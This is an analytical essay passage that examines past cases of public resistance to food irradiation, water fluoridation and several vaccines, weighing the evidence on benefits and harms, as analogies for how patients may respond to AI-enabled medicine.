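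Participants made sealed bids in ten rounds, and a random draw decided which round counted. The highest bidder in that round won but paid only the second-highest bid, so nobody could gain by bidding less than the exchange was worth to them. After a neutral description and five rounds, the researchers gave some participants a favorable account from the American Council on Science and Health, which stressed that irradiation kills bacteria and that medical bodies approve of it. Others got an unfavorable account from Food and Water, Inc., a campaign group, which warned of cancer and nutrient loss and pointed out that proper cooking removes the same threats as irradiation. A third group got both accounts.

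The favorable account raised bids for the irradiated sandwich, and the unfavorable one lowered them. When people read both, bids kept falling, and by the last round 63% of that group bid nothing, according to Iowa State University's *Negative Information Outweighs Positive in Food Safety Controversies* (2001). Rousu and Shogren (2006), in *Valuing Conflicting Public Information About a New Technology*, used the same data to estimate how many participants would buy the irradiated sandwich in a shop if it cost 30 cents more than an ordinary $2 sandwich.

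| Account received | Participants | Would buy before | Would buy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable only | 18 | 39% | 56% |
| Unfavorable only | 19 | 26% | 5% |
| Both | 50 | 38% | 18% |

Rousu and Shogren also estimated how much people gained, by their own judgment, from changing their minds. The favorable account was worth 65 cents to each person it won over, and the unfavorable account was worth $1.80 to each person it put off. When people read both accounts, the gain for those put off fell to 60 cents, and no one switched to the irradiated sandwich. People who worried more about food safety were more likely to switch away from it, even though safety is its selling point.

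Fox and colleagues concluded that if this pattern were widespread, it would reward people who make inaccurate claims about new technologies. That may be true, but the participants were not necessarily foolish. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers put the risk of trichinosis from an ordinary pork sandwich at about 1 in 2.6 million. Giving up such a small benefit to avoid a doubtful cancer risk loses very little. The groups were also small, and the 17-point rise in the first row of the table represents three people.

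*Experimental Methods in Consumer Preference Studies*, by Fox, Hayes and colleagues, describes the earlier version of the auction, which gives another reason for caution. Of 15 adults who held an ordinary sandwich, 11 bid for an irradiated one. Of another 15 who held an irradiated sandwich, 11 bid for an ordinary one, some bidding more than $2. Perhaps the two groups happened to have opposite tastes, but people who come to an auction may simply like to bid.

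Later, Sean Fox, the economist behind both experiments, surveyed shoppers by mail without telling them anything about irradiation. Of the 715 who replied, 79% said they would choose meat treated by irradiation or steam pasteurization over ordinary meat at the same price, and 55% said they would still choose it if it cost more (Food Safety Consortium's *Consumers Say Safe Meat Worth the Higher Cost* (2005)). The respondents were not spending any money, and no campaign group had spoken to them first. I expect real sales to be lower for both reasons.

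### Where companies irradiate food now

Omaha Steaks, Schwan's and the supermarket chain Wegmans were still selling irradiated ground beef in 2025, according to Food Safety News' *For food safety's sake, zap it with irradiation* (2025).

Irradiation has a steadier market in fruit, because importing countries want to keep out insects such as fruit flies, and a low dose stops the insects from breeding without cooking the fruit. Furuta's *Recent Status of Food Irradiation* (2011) lists mangoes from India, Australia and the Philippines, longans and dragon fruit from Vietnam, and six kinds of fruit from Thailand among the crops that exporters irradiate for quarantine. American rules allow irradiation of most fresh produce only against such pests, not for food safety, according to the National Mango Board's *Proper Labeling of Irradiated of Produce* (2017). Asian countries, led by China, irradiate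 far more food than Europe does.

EU plants irradiated 5,029 tonnes of food across 2020 and 2021, 35.8% less than in the previous two years, according to the European Commission. Frog legs made up 76.4% of this and poultry 11.9%, so herbs and spices, the only foods on the common EU list, made up less than 12%. Belgium alone treated 4,173 tonnes, according to the Commission's *Annexes to the Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2023). The total fell again in 2022 and 2023, according to Food Safety News' *Use of food irradiation in Europe drops again*.

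Spices suit irradiation because heat and steam can drive off their flavor. American companies also don't have to label a processed food just because it contains an irradiated spice, whereas EU law requires the ingredient list to say that the spice was irradiated.

### Weak demand or rejection?

Low sales don't prove that anyone rejected irradiated food. Most products fail because too few people want them at the price, and many Americans had no opinion about irradiation. In a 2002 review of purchase studies, Fox cited a survey of 10,780 adults in which only 48% had heard of food irradiation.

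Shoppers who reject irradiation should avoid irradiated food even when it costs no more, while those who just don't value it should take it at the same price but refuse to pay extra. In the mail survey, 21% did not choose treated meat at an equal price, and another 24% chose it then but not when it cost more. The auctions can't separate the two groups because nobody could bid less than zero, so a zero bid might come from someone who feared the sandwich or from someone who saw no reason to pay for it.

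The American beef market looks to me mostly like weak demand, made worse by the failure of its main supplier.

Shops declined to stock irradiated poultry in the 1990s, which looks more like rejection, but by companies that feared a boycott rather than by shoppers.

A grocer had little reason to take that risk. Customers can cook a hamburger thoroughly and wash their hands, and meat plants can improve their hygiene or use steam. Labeling one package of beef as safer may also make customers doubt the beef next to it. By a government estimate, irradiating half of America's meat and poultry would prevent hundreds of thousands of illnesses a year, but the people who avoided getting sick would never know it, so they would not complain if a shop stopped selling irradiated meat.

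Irradiation is therefore weaker evidence than GM crops for the second premise, lasting rejection. Its nearest counterpart in AI-enabled medicine is probably software that catches a few extra errors among thousands of scans. Hospitals could decline to buy it even if no patients objected, so low sales would be weak evidence of what patients thought of AI.

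## Water fluoridation: rejected by vote and by law

Americans who want irradiated beef can look for a shop that sells it, but they can't choose fluoridated tap water for themselves, because everyone on a water supply gets the same water. People have therefore fought over fluoridation in council chambers, courts and polling stations.

### Why fluoride goes in the water

Bacteria on the teeth turn sugar into acid, which dissolves minerals in the enamel. Saliva puts some of the minerals back. Fluoride in the mouth helps this repair and makes the new surface harder for acid to dissolve. Children who swallow fluoride also build some of it into teeth that are still forming. *Control of Dental Caries in Children and Adolescents Using Fluoride* describes the benefit of swallowed fluoride as minor, but notes that researchers can hardly separate it from the benefit of contact with the teeth. If fluoride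 works mainly by contact, toothpaste can provide much of the same benefit as fluoridated water.

Water fluoridation grew out of the dentist Frederick McKay's investigation, in the early 1900s, of brown stains on people's teeth in Colorado Springs. Natural fluoride in the water had caused the stains, and people in places with such water also had fewer cavities. Researchers then looked for a concentration that would prevent decay without staining. American health authorities now recommend 0.7 milligrams per liter. The World Health Organization's limit is 1.5, and the US legal maximum, which matters mainly where water naturally contains a lot of fluoride, is 4.

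Supporters liked fluoridation because it required no effort from the people it protected. In 1942 the public health dentist David Ast, who proposed testing it, hoped to protect people en masse and "not have to depend on the individual to do anything about it" (quoted in *Oral Health of Women and Children*). Fluoridated water reaches children whose parents never take them to a dentist, but people who object to it have to buy bottled water or a filter that removes fluoride. That is hardest for the poor families the measure was supposed to help most.

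Opponents often argue that fluoride differs from chlorine, which water suppliers also add, because chlorine treats the water while fluoride treats the person who drinks it.

### A benefit that toothpaste made smaller

Grand Rapids, Michigan, began adding fluoride to its water in 1945, with nearby Muskegon as the comparison city. By 1950 tooth decay in Grand Rapids children had fallen by 60%, according to *Community Water Fluoridation and Birth Outcomes*. Other cities reported similar results, and the share of Americans with fluoridated water rose from 3.3% in 1951 to 63% in 2018.

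The early fluoridation trials were weaker than this suggests. Martin (1989), in *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy*, describes a 1960 book by a critic named Sutton, who examined the classic North American studies and found serious flaws of method in each. Social scientists who wrote about the controversy ignored his book.

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, later took a similar view of the old studies. In *Water fluoridation for the prevention of dental caries*, Iheozor-Ejiofor, Walsh and colleagues (2024) looked for studies that measured children's teeth around the time fluoridation began and again some years later, in places with and without it. None of the studies they found had assigned towns to fluoridation at random. The reviewers grouped studies from 1975 or earlier separately from later ones because fluoride toothpaste became common around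 then.

In older studies, fluoridation prevented an average of 2.1 decayed baby teeth per child, according to Cochrane's *Water fluoridation less effective now than in past*. In newer studies, which covered 2,908 children in Britain and Australia, it prevented an average of 0.24. The range of uncertainty around the newer figure ran from 0.03 more decayed teeth per child to 0.52 fewer, so there may have been no benefit. The share of children with no decay in their baby teeth was 4 percentage points higher with fluoridation, but there may have been no difference here either.

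The reviewers rated the older evidence as very low certainty and the newer evidence as low, so the benefit may not have fallen by exactly nine-tenths. A large fall is still plausible, because children who brush with fluoride toothpaste twice a day have less to gain from fluoridated water. The review found no eligible studies of adults. LOTUS, a separate study of dental records from 6.4 million adults and adolescents in England, found that people in fluoridated areas needed slightly fewer invasive treatments.

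Defenders of fluoridation argue that it is still worthwhile. *Water fluoridation today* (Rugg-Gunn, Lowry and colleagues, 2026) argues that water and toothpaste each add to the other's effect. The American Dental Association's figure of a 25% reduction in decay can be consistent with Cochrane's figure of a quarter of a tooth. If children in a town average one decayed baby tooth each, a 25% reduction is a quarter of a tooth per child. The percentage has fallen less than the number of teeth saved because children now have less decay to prevent.

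The known side effect is fluorosis, a marking of the enamel that is usually faint. Iheozor-Ejiofor and colleagues estimate that at 0.7 milligrams of fluoride per liter, about 40% of people have some fluorosis and about 12% have enough to mind how it looks. That is a fairly large drawback for a benefit of a quarter of a tooth, although some of those people would have had fluorosis without fluoridation.

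The premise that past technologies were beneficial therefore holds better for fluoridation in the 1950s than for fluoridation today. Voters who turned fluoride down in 1955 probably gave up much more than Utah did in 2025. Any projection of the harm from a national ban depends heavily on which of the two effects the forecaster uses.

### Fluoride and children's IQ

The most serious claim against fluoride is that it harms developing brains. In 2024 the National Toxicology Program, a US government body that evaluates chemicals, reviewed the research and concluded with moderate confidence that exposure above 1.5 milligrams per liter is associated with lower IQ in children. According to the program's *Fluoride Exposure*, there were too few data to determine whether 0.7 milligrams per liter has this effect. Most of the evidence came from countries such as China, India and Mexico, and the review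 did not assess fluoride's benefits.

A finding of harm at 1.5 mg/L of fluoride still matters to people whose water contains 0.7 mg/L. Regulators usually try to keep exposure well below the lowest harmful level, often by a factor of ten, because some people are more sensitive or drink far more water than others. Here the gap is only about a factor of two, and people also get fluoride from tea and toothpaste.

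*Fluoride Exposure and Children's IQ Scores* (Taylor, Eftim and colleagues, 2025) combined 74 studies, many of them at high doses, and found that higher fluoride exposure was associated with lower IQ. The association disappeared when the analysis included only groups whose water contained less than 1.5 milligrams per liter. It remained below 1.5 when fluoride was measured in urine, which reflects all sources. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, it remained below 1.5 for both water and urine. Critics of fluoridation can fairly cite that last result, but it does not settle whether fluoride affects IQ at the recommended 0.7 milligrams per liter, because "below 1.5" includes water with twice that amount.

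Some of the most worrying evidence comes from pregnant women in Mexico. *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water*, a European review, reports that each additional 0.5 milligrams per liter of fluoride in the mother's urine was associated with a 2.5-point lower IQ in the child at ages 6 to 12. The association seemed to begin above 1 milligram per liter. In *Fluoride and Neurodevelopmental Hazard Modelling*, Kumar, Moss and colleagues examined similar data from several cohorts, found that the results conflicted, and concluded that nobody had adequately demonstrated a hazard at the levels used in fluoridation.

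Two large American studies suggest that water fluoridation is safe. *Childhood fluoride exposure and cognition across the life course* (Warren, Rumore and colleagues, 2025) followed a nationally representative group of high school students into midlife. It found no evidence that recommended levels of fluoride lowered cognitive skills, according to Scientific American's *Fluoride in Tap Water Not Linked to Lower Child IQ*. *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course* (Warren, Rumore and colleagues, 2026) used Wisconsin state records of IQ tests and also found no harm in adolescence or later life.

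The Wisconsin study provides some evidence about drinking fluoridated water during childhood but almost none about exposure in the womb, because its participants left high school in 1957 and nearly all of them were born before any American city added fluoride to its water. The researchers also inferred exposure from where people lived and had no data on other sources of fluoride, as Psychiatric News' *U.S. levels of water fluoridation not linked with lower IQ* points out.

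A study from August 2026 did look at pregnancy. Researchers linked the home addresses of pregnant women in 23 states to fluoride measurements from their local water systems, and later tested 2,514 of their children. Fluoride levels below about 0.675 milligrams per liter made no difference to the children's scores, according to the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026). Above that level, each additional 0.5 milligrams per liter was associated with a score 3.36 points lower on tests of fluid cognition, which covers skills such as problem-solving and memory. The study found no link with vocabulary or other learned knowledge.

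At 0.7, that slope implies a loss of less than a fifth of a point, and at 1.5, about five and a half points. Taken at face value, the result is a much stronger argument against water with high natural fluoride than against fluoridation at the recommended level. However, few women drank water in the range that matters, which weakens the result. Aegis Dental Network's *Prenatal fluoride exposure may be linked to lower fluid reasoning* reports that 17% of the children (roughly 430) had estimated exposures of 0.7 or more. The estimates were based on neighborhoods rather than on what each woman drank, and families in high-fluoride places may differ in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The point at which harm begins is also uncertain, and if it were slightly lower, the estimated loss at 0.7 would be larger.

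A large effect at 0.7 mg/L now looks unlikely, because it should have shown up in the American data. A small effect during pregnancy is still possible, and a parent who worries about it is not irrational, especially now that the benefit of fluoridation is a quarter of a tooth per child.

### A court ruling and its reversal

In 2016 Food & Water Watch, which also campaigned against irradiated food, joined the Fluoride Action Network and others in petitioning the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to ban adding fluoride to drinking water. The EPA refused, and the groups sued under the Toxic Substances Control Act. In 2024 Judge Edward Chen, of the federal district court in northern California, found that fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per liter posed an "unreasonable risk" of reducing children's IQ and ordered the EPA to address the risk.

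Chen had to decide whether fluoridation posed an unreasonable risk, which is a narrower question than whether it is a good idea. The law requires judges in such cases to disregard costs and other factors unrelated to risk, so preventing tooth decay did not count in fluoride's favor. The plaintiffs had to show only that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated the ruling on May 21, 2026, in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, objecting to how Chen had run the case. After a first trial, both sides eventually asked him to decide on the evidence he had already heard, but he insisted on waiting for the National Toxicology Program's review and holding a second trial. The appeals court sent the case back to him to decide on the first trial's record alone.

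The appeals judges did not consider the science, so their reversal is not evidence that fluoride is safe. But it removes the finding that campaigners could cite. According to Borst (2026), in *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*, Chen must now rule without the completed government review, which had supplied much of his evidence. The Supreme Court gave the plaintiffs until October 18, 2026 to ask it to take the case.

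### When voters decided

Fluoridation met widespread resistance almost as soon as American cities adopted it on a large scale in the 1950s. Cities held many referendums, and over the following decades voters rejected fluoride in most of them. Since dentists and doctors overwhelmingly supported fluoridation, social scientists wanted to know why voters opposed it.

Many researchers first looked to the voters for an explanation. One early study found that opponents were less likely to have finished high school, but later work found the most opposition among people with a middle level of education. Another popular theory held that people who felt powerless opposed fluoridation to hit back at the powerful. Neither theory explained why voters repeatedly rejected fluoridation by wide margins after polls before the campaign had shown a large majority for it.

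In 1969 Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal published the largest study of how cities handled fluoridation, covering more than 700 of them. Martin reports that they found the most trouble in the most educated communities and the least in stable blue-collar cities. They attributed much of the difference to local government, concluding that "broad popular participation spells defeat to fluoridation." In cities where parties ran local elections, residents had little direct say and officials tended to adopt fluoridation. Nonpartisan governments gave residents more ways to take part, which more often led to a referendum, and fluoridation usually lost.

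Part of this gap may come from which cities held votes. Referendums usually happen where opponents are already strong enough to force one, so the councils in some of the cities that voted no might have rejected fluoridation too.

Crain, Katz and Rosenthal also found that cities were more likely to adopt fluoridation when the mayor publicly supported it. A mayor's support did not always persuade voters. In 1985, San Antonio's mayor, Henry Cisneros, asked how medical experts would react if his were the only major Texas city to reject a proven health measure, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *San Antonio's Battle Over Fluoridation*, but voters rejected fluoridation anyway. Robert Wagner, New York's mayor in the 1950s and early 1960s, delayed, heard out everyone who wanted to speak, and eventually got fluoride through the city government, according to Gotham Center's *Fluoride in the Water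 and the Paranoid Style*.

The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky offered an explanation for the late swings. During a campaign, voters heard apparent experts on both sides and could not tell how much more weight one side deserved. Many concluded that the experts disagreed and voted against a risk they did not have to take. Bidders in the Iowa pork auctions reacted similarly to conflicting accounts of irradiation.

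Martin thought Sapolsky's explanation left too much out. It does not explain why campaigns against fluoride kept succeeding for decades while similar campaigns against pasteurized milk faded. He also complained that researchers assumed the science was settled and treated opposition as a malfunction to be explained. The Cochrane review makes that complaint seem more reasonable than it did in 1989.

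Voters could still overrule a council that approved fluoride despite past votes against it. Portland, Oregon, had voted against fluoride three times since 1956, but its council unanimously approved it in September 2012, according to High Country News' *Don't drink the water*. A local group forced another referendum, and in 2013 voters rejected fluoride for the fourth time.

Yet most Americans came to drink fluoridated water during the decades when it was losing referendums, because many cities and states never put it to a vote. "Lasting rejection" describes Portland but not the country as a whole. *Community Water Fluoridation in Focus* reports that the share of Americans with fluoridated water peaked in 2012 and had fallen by 2020, several years before any state banned fluoridation.

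### The bans of 2025 and after

In 2025, Utah and Florida moved the decision on fluoridation from towns to the state. Officials in both states cited research linking fluoridation to lower IQ, according to the Ford School's *Community water fluoridation has no negative impact on cognitive function*. The Wisconsin study came out a year later. Publishing it earlier might not have changed much in Utah, where the governor had also objected on grounds of consent.

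A state ban also overrides towns whose voters had approved fluoride, so it is harder to present these bans simply as a victory for local choice.

Other states went the opposite way. Connecticut passed a law in June 2025 that requires water systems serving at least 20,000 people to keep adding fluoride. In Louisiana, personal calls from constituents and testimony from dentists helped shift votes against a bill to restrict fluoridation, according to *Winning on Water Fluoridation* by CareQuest, a nonprofit that supports fluoridation. On the other side of the debate, Terrell (2026) complained in *Bills to Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down*, published in a conservative magazine on December 1, that organized dental and public health groups had weakened or killed such bills.

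Some places have ended fluoridation with little dispute. Davie County, North Carolina, did so in August 2026 after conflict in the Middle East disrupted its fluoride supply (Blythe, 2026, *Davie County ends water fluoridation after supply chain problems*). County officials also argued that people should choose for themselves, and the shortage let them act on that view without first having to win a debate about dental health.

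The EPA appealed Chen's ruling under President Biden and continued the appeal under President Trump, even though Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is a longtime critic of fluoridation. The agency is also reviewing fluoride's safety under a different law, the Safe Drinking Water Act, and has published the protocol it will use to assess toxicity, according to Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride*. That law governs the legal maximum for fluoride in drinking water, now 4 milligrams per liter. If the EPA lowered the maximum to less than 0.7, fluoridation would end across the country without another vote in any state.

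### Calgary's stop and restart

The city council of Calgary, in western Canada, stopped adding fluoride to the city's water in 2011. Edmonton, the other large city in the province, continued. Researchers could therefore compare children in two similar cities under the same provincial health system, before and after Calgary stopped.

Lindsay McLaren, a public health researcher at the University of Calgary, and her colleagues examined the teeth of second graders, who are about seven years old. Decay in baby teeth rose in both cities, but more in Calgary. By the 2018–19 school year, about 65% of Calgary's second graders had had decay in their baby teeth, compared with about 55% in Edmonton. The results were less clear for permanent teeth, which children that age have had for only a year or two.

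A gap of 10 percentage points is more than twice the effect the Cochrane reviewers estimated from modern studies of starting fluoridation. They accepted only one study of stopping it, and found that evidence too weak to support any conclusion. Calgary is a single city, and its families may have changed in other ways over the same years. Decay also rose in Edmonton, where the water stayed the same, so something besides fluoride was clearly raising it. Still, the comparison with Edmonton is much better evidence than Calgary's increase alone. Kumar and colleagues add that children's IQ scores in Calgary did not improve after the city stopped, although one would expect them to if fluoridation had been noticeably lowering them.

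In October 2021, about 62% of Calgary voters supported bringing fluoride back. The city resumed fluoridation in mid-2025, within months of Utah's ban. Unlike American voters in the 1950s, these voters could look at a decade without fluoride in their own city and a count of the cavities. Nobody can show that the count decided the vote, but most of them chose to change their water, unlike the confused voters Sapolsky described, who keep it as it is.

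## Vaccines: refused by individuals

Unlike fluoridated water, a vaccine is given to one person at a time, and in most countries that person or a parent can refuse it. Vaccine refusal is therefore the closest of the older cases to a patient declining a treatment, but it can also make other people sick.

### How one refusal affects others

The basic reproduction number, or R0, is the average number of people an infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune, each infected person infects an average of R0 × (1 − p) others. Outbreaks shrink when that number is below 1, which happens when p is greater than 1 − 1/R0. Above this threshold, immune people protect the rest by breaking chains of infection, which is called herd protection.

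Measles has an R0 of 12 to 18 (Michaud, 2026, *Measles Elimination Status*). The herd immunity threshold is therefore between 1 − 1/12, or about 92%, and 1 − 1/18, or about 94%. Two doses of measles vaccine prevent about 97% of infections, so roughly 95% to 97% of people need the vaccine. PAHO (2025), the World Health Organization's regional office for the Americas, sets the requirement at 95% in every community.

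Michaud reports that 92.4% of American children entering kindergarten in 2025 had received both doses. At that level about 90% would be immune, and each case would infect between 1.2 and 1.9 others, so an outbreak would grow. In Idaho, where coverage was 75.2%, each case would infect between three and five. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that people mix at random. Unvaccinated children often live near one another and attend the same schools, so a state can reach 95% coverage and still have outbreaks.

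Measles can thus spread when as few as one person in 12 is susceptible, or one in 18 at the higher R0, and those susceptible people include babies too young for the vaccine. A drug company would lose few sales if one patient in 12 refused its product, but for a disease this contagious, refusal by a small minority is enough to undo much of the vaccine's benefit.

### MMR: a false claim of harm

In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues published a paper in The Lancet about 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. For eight of the children, parents or a doctor had linked the first symptoms to the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Children get their first MMR dose at about the age when parents begin to notice autism, so some cases will follow the vaccine by chance. The researchers had no comparison group and wrote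 that they had not proved a link. Wakefield nevertheless suggested at a press conference that parents choose separate vaccines.

Larger studies soon tested the idea. Danish researchers followed about 537,000 children and found that autism was no more common in those who had received MMR than in those who had not. A later Danish study of about 657,000 children found the same. Jess Steier, a scientist quoted by PhillyVoice, counts at least 43 high-quality studies, covering almost six million people, that found no connection between vaccines and autism. Meanwhile, the journalist Brian Deer discovered that lawyers preparing to sue vaccine makers had paid Wakefield. In 2010 The Lancet retracted the paper, and Britain's medical regulator struck Wakefield off its register.

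The share of English children who had received MMR by age two fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04, and did not return to 90% until about 2011. Measles returned after a delay. Confirmed cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to more than 1,300 in 2008, and a large outbreak around Swansea in 2012–13 infected many teenagers whose parents had skipped their MMR vaccination years before.

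Among American parents, doubt about whether the MMR vaccine causes autism now seems more common than firm belief that it does. In a 2025 survey, 9% thought that MMR causes autism and 48% said they did not know enough to say, but 90% called the vaccine important for children in their community (Patient Care Online, 2025).

### Japan's HPV vaccine: symptoms without a proven cause

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancers. Japan began subsidizing the HPV vaccine in 2010, and about 70% of girls in the first eligible age groups received it. In April 2013 the government added it to the routine schedule. By then, some girls had reported lasting pain, difficulty walking and uncontrolled movements after vaccination, and television programs had shown these girls. In June the health ministry stopped actively recommending the vaccine while it investigated the reports.

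The vaccine remained legal and free, but local governments stopped sending families notices inviting them to get it. Uptake in the next age groups fell below 1%.

The symptoms were real, but it was unclear whether the vaccine had caused them. Nagoya surveyed almost 30,000 young women about 24 symptoms, and none was significantly more common among those who had received the vaccine. A mail survey could miss a very rare reaction, but it is good evidence against a common one. The WHO's vaccine safety committee criticized Japan's decision as based on weak evidence.

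The ministry resumed its recommendation in April 2022, almost nine years later, and offered free doses to women who had missed them. According to an early national estimate, fewer than a third of girls born between 2004 and 2009 had started the course by March 2023. Modelers expect the suspension to cause thousands of additional deaths. Ireland and Denmark had similar scares but kept recommending the vaccine, and their vaccination rates recovered much faster.

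Japanese families made these decisions individually, but the ministry changed them by withdrawing its recommendation, which had almost the same effect as a ban.

### LYMErix: weak sales and unproven fears

The vaccine LYMErix prevented Lyme disease by acting inside the ticks that spread it. Vaccinated people made antibodies against OspA, a protein on the surface of the Lyme bacterium. A feeding tick swallowed the antibodies with the blood, and they killed the bacteria before the bacteria could reach the person. In a trial of about 11,000 people, three doses prevented 76% of cases. The FDA approved LYMErix in December 1998.

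Researchers had already noticed that part of OspA resembled a human protein, and suggested that this might explain why some Lyme patients have arthritis that persists after antibiotics. If so, the vaccine might conceivably cause arthritis too. Some recipients reported joint pain and sued the manufacturer. An FDA panel reviewed the evidence in 2001 and found no proof that the vaccine had caused the arthritis. The company withdrew the vaccine in February 2002, citing poor sales.

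The fears probably hurt sales, but the vaccine had other weaknesses. It required three doses over a year and possibly boosters later. The FDA had not approved it for children under 15, who often catch Lyme disease, and the government's advisers only advised most people in risky areas to consider it. Doctors can usually cure Lyme disease with antibiotics if they catch it early. Because people don't infect each other, there was no herd protection to justify a public campaign. As with irradiated beef, it is hard to tell whether the public rejected the product or demand was simply weak.

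No company has sold a human Lyme vaccine since, although veterinarians still vaccinate dogs. Pfizer and the French company Valneva have tested a successor, VLA15, in a late-stage trial of more than 9,000 people and planned to apply for approval in 2026. It also targets OspA, but its designers removed the part that resembles the human protein. Although nobody had confirmed that this part caused harm, removing it was probably sensible because keeping it would have revived the same dispute.

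### RotaShield and Dengvaxia: real harms

In August 1998 the FDA approved RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhea. In the pre-approval trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part and blocks it. That was too few cases to distinguish from chance. By July 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had 15 reports of intussusception from doctors and others, and it asked doctors to stop using the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield that October. Later studies put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 infants.

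American parents lost little without RotaShield, since rotavirus killed only a few dozen American children a year. In poor countries rotavirus killed hundreds of thousands a year, and the vaccine would have saved far more children there than it harmed. But health ministries were unlikely to adopt a product that Americans had judged too dangerous for their own infants. Manufacturers tested the next two rotavirus vaccines on more than 60,000 infants each, enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's, and most American infants now receive one of them.

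The harm from Dengvaxia was harder to foresee and did more damage to trust. There are four types of dengue virus. A first infection is often mild, but it leaves antibodies that can help a different type enter cells, so the second infection tends to be worse. Dengvaxia protected children who had already had dengue, but in other children it acted like a first infection, so their first real one could be severe. The American dengue researcher Scott Halstead warned of this in 2016, the year the Philippines began giving the vaccine in schools.

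In November 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine did raise the risk of severe dengue in people with no previous infection. More than 800,000 Filipino children had received at least one dose. The government stopped the program within days. The Public Attorney's Office, a government agency, then blamed the vaccine for the deaths of particular children, in many cases without good evidence that dengue or the vaccine had killed them.

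The Vaccine Confidence Project, a research group in London, surveyed Filipinos in 2015 and again in 2018. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93% to 32%, and the share who strongly agreed they were safe fell from 82% to 21%. In 2019 the Philippines had more than 40,000 measles cases and more than 500 deaths. Measles vaccination had already been falling for several years, so Dengvaxia was not the only cause. Still, a justified fear of Dengvaxia had clearly spread to other vaccines that had nothing wrong with them.

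RotaShield's withdrawal did no such lasting damage in the United States. One plausible reason is that the agency that monitors vaccines found the problem itself and acted within a year. In the Philippines, the government had promoted the dengue vaccine to schoolchildren just before a national election, over some doctors' objections, and it was the company that disclosed the problem.

### When refusal is right

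Whether a refusal was a mistake depends on what people could have known when they refused. An American parent who turned down RotaShield in August 1999 was right. So was a parent in Manila who refused Dengvaxia in December 2017 for a child who had never had dengue, although the same parent would have been wrong to refuse the measles vaccine. British parents who hesitated over MMR in March 1998 had heard an alarming claim that a doctor published in a respected journal. By 2005 the large studies had made the case for hesitating much weaker.

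Counting all five vaccines as beneficial technologies that the public rejected therefore overstates the argument. The first premise fails for RotaShield in rich countries and for Dengvaxia in children who had not been tested for past dengue infection. LYMErix probably worked, but its benefit was modest for most people. Only MMR and the HPV vaccine fit the premise well. Medical AI requires the same care, because some products will turn out to be harmful and patients will have been right to refuse them.

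### American vaccine policy in 2025 and 2026

Kennedy, the US health secretary, replaced all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines in June 2025 to "re-establish public confidence," PhillyVoice reports. In August 2025 his department began to wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, that were developing mRNA vaccines. Patients will not be able to accept or refuse any vaccine that goes undeveloped as a result. mRNA vaccines, which many people received against COVID-19, carry instructions that make the body's cells produce a piece of a virus. Kennedy argued that they protect poorly against respiratory infections. Supporters replied that manufacturers can redesign them faster than older kinds, which matters most in a pandemic.

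In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children from 17 to 11, a schedule close to Denmark's, according to Axios' *Trump administration sparks midterm vaccine war* (2026). KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, lists the COVID-19 and hepatitis A vaccines among those that lost their routine status. For some of these, the CDC replaced the routine recommendation with "shared clinical decision-making," meaning that families decide after talking to a health care provider (CIDRAP, *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*).

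Denmark is a rich country whose children do well with fewer vaccines, as the administration could fairly point out, but it differs from the United States in ways that weaken the comparison. It has free universal health care and fewer severe outcomes from the diseases it does not vaccinate against, according to a Danish official whose point Techdirt repeats. Danish parents are also less likely than American parents to delay taking a seriously ill baby to a doctor because of the bill.

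The American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued over the changes, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked them because Kennedy had not followed legally required procedures (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026). The administration appealed, and President Trump issued an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and called on parents and doctors to space out the rest (Law360, *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*). By October he had also called for splitting MMR into three separate vaccines given over multiple visits (KFF, 2026), as Wakefield suggested in 1998. Merck stopped making the separate vaccines for the American market in 2009.

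Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that the CDC's process for recommending vaccines had stopped by September 2026. By March, 30 states had already stopped using the CDC's recommendations as their benchmark for some or all childhood vaccines, according to KFF, and private insurers had promised to keep covering every vaccine through 2026. But Idaho and Florida were moving to weaken school vaccine requirements. Which vaccines an American child is supposed to receive now depends more on the state where the child lives.

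### The return of measles

The United States recorded more than 5,400 measles cases in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025 (CBS News, *The U.S. has lost measles elimination status*, 2026). Michaud reports that states counted three measles deaths in 2025 and eight in 2026. On November 17, PAHO announced that the country had lost the elimination status it had held since 2000 (ABC News, *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says*, 2026). A country loses this status when measles spreads continuously for 12 months. According to CDC figures, 96% of patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status, and 11% were hospitalized (reproduced in Respiratory Therapy, *United States Measles Cases 2026*, 2026).

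The dates only partly support blaming Kennedy for the return of measles. Two-dose coverage among US kindergartners had already fallen from 95.2% in 2019–20 to about 92.5% by 2024–25. Canada, where he has no authority, lost its elimination status a year before the United States did, and Mexico had more than 6,000 cases in 2025. All three countries had communities with low vaccination rates before 2025.

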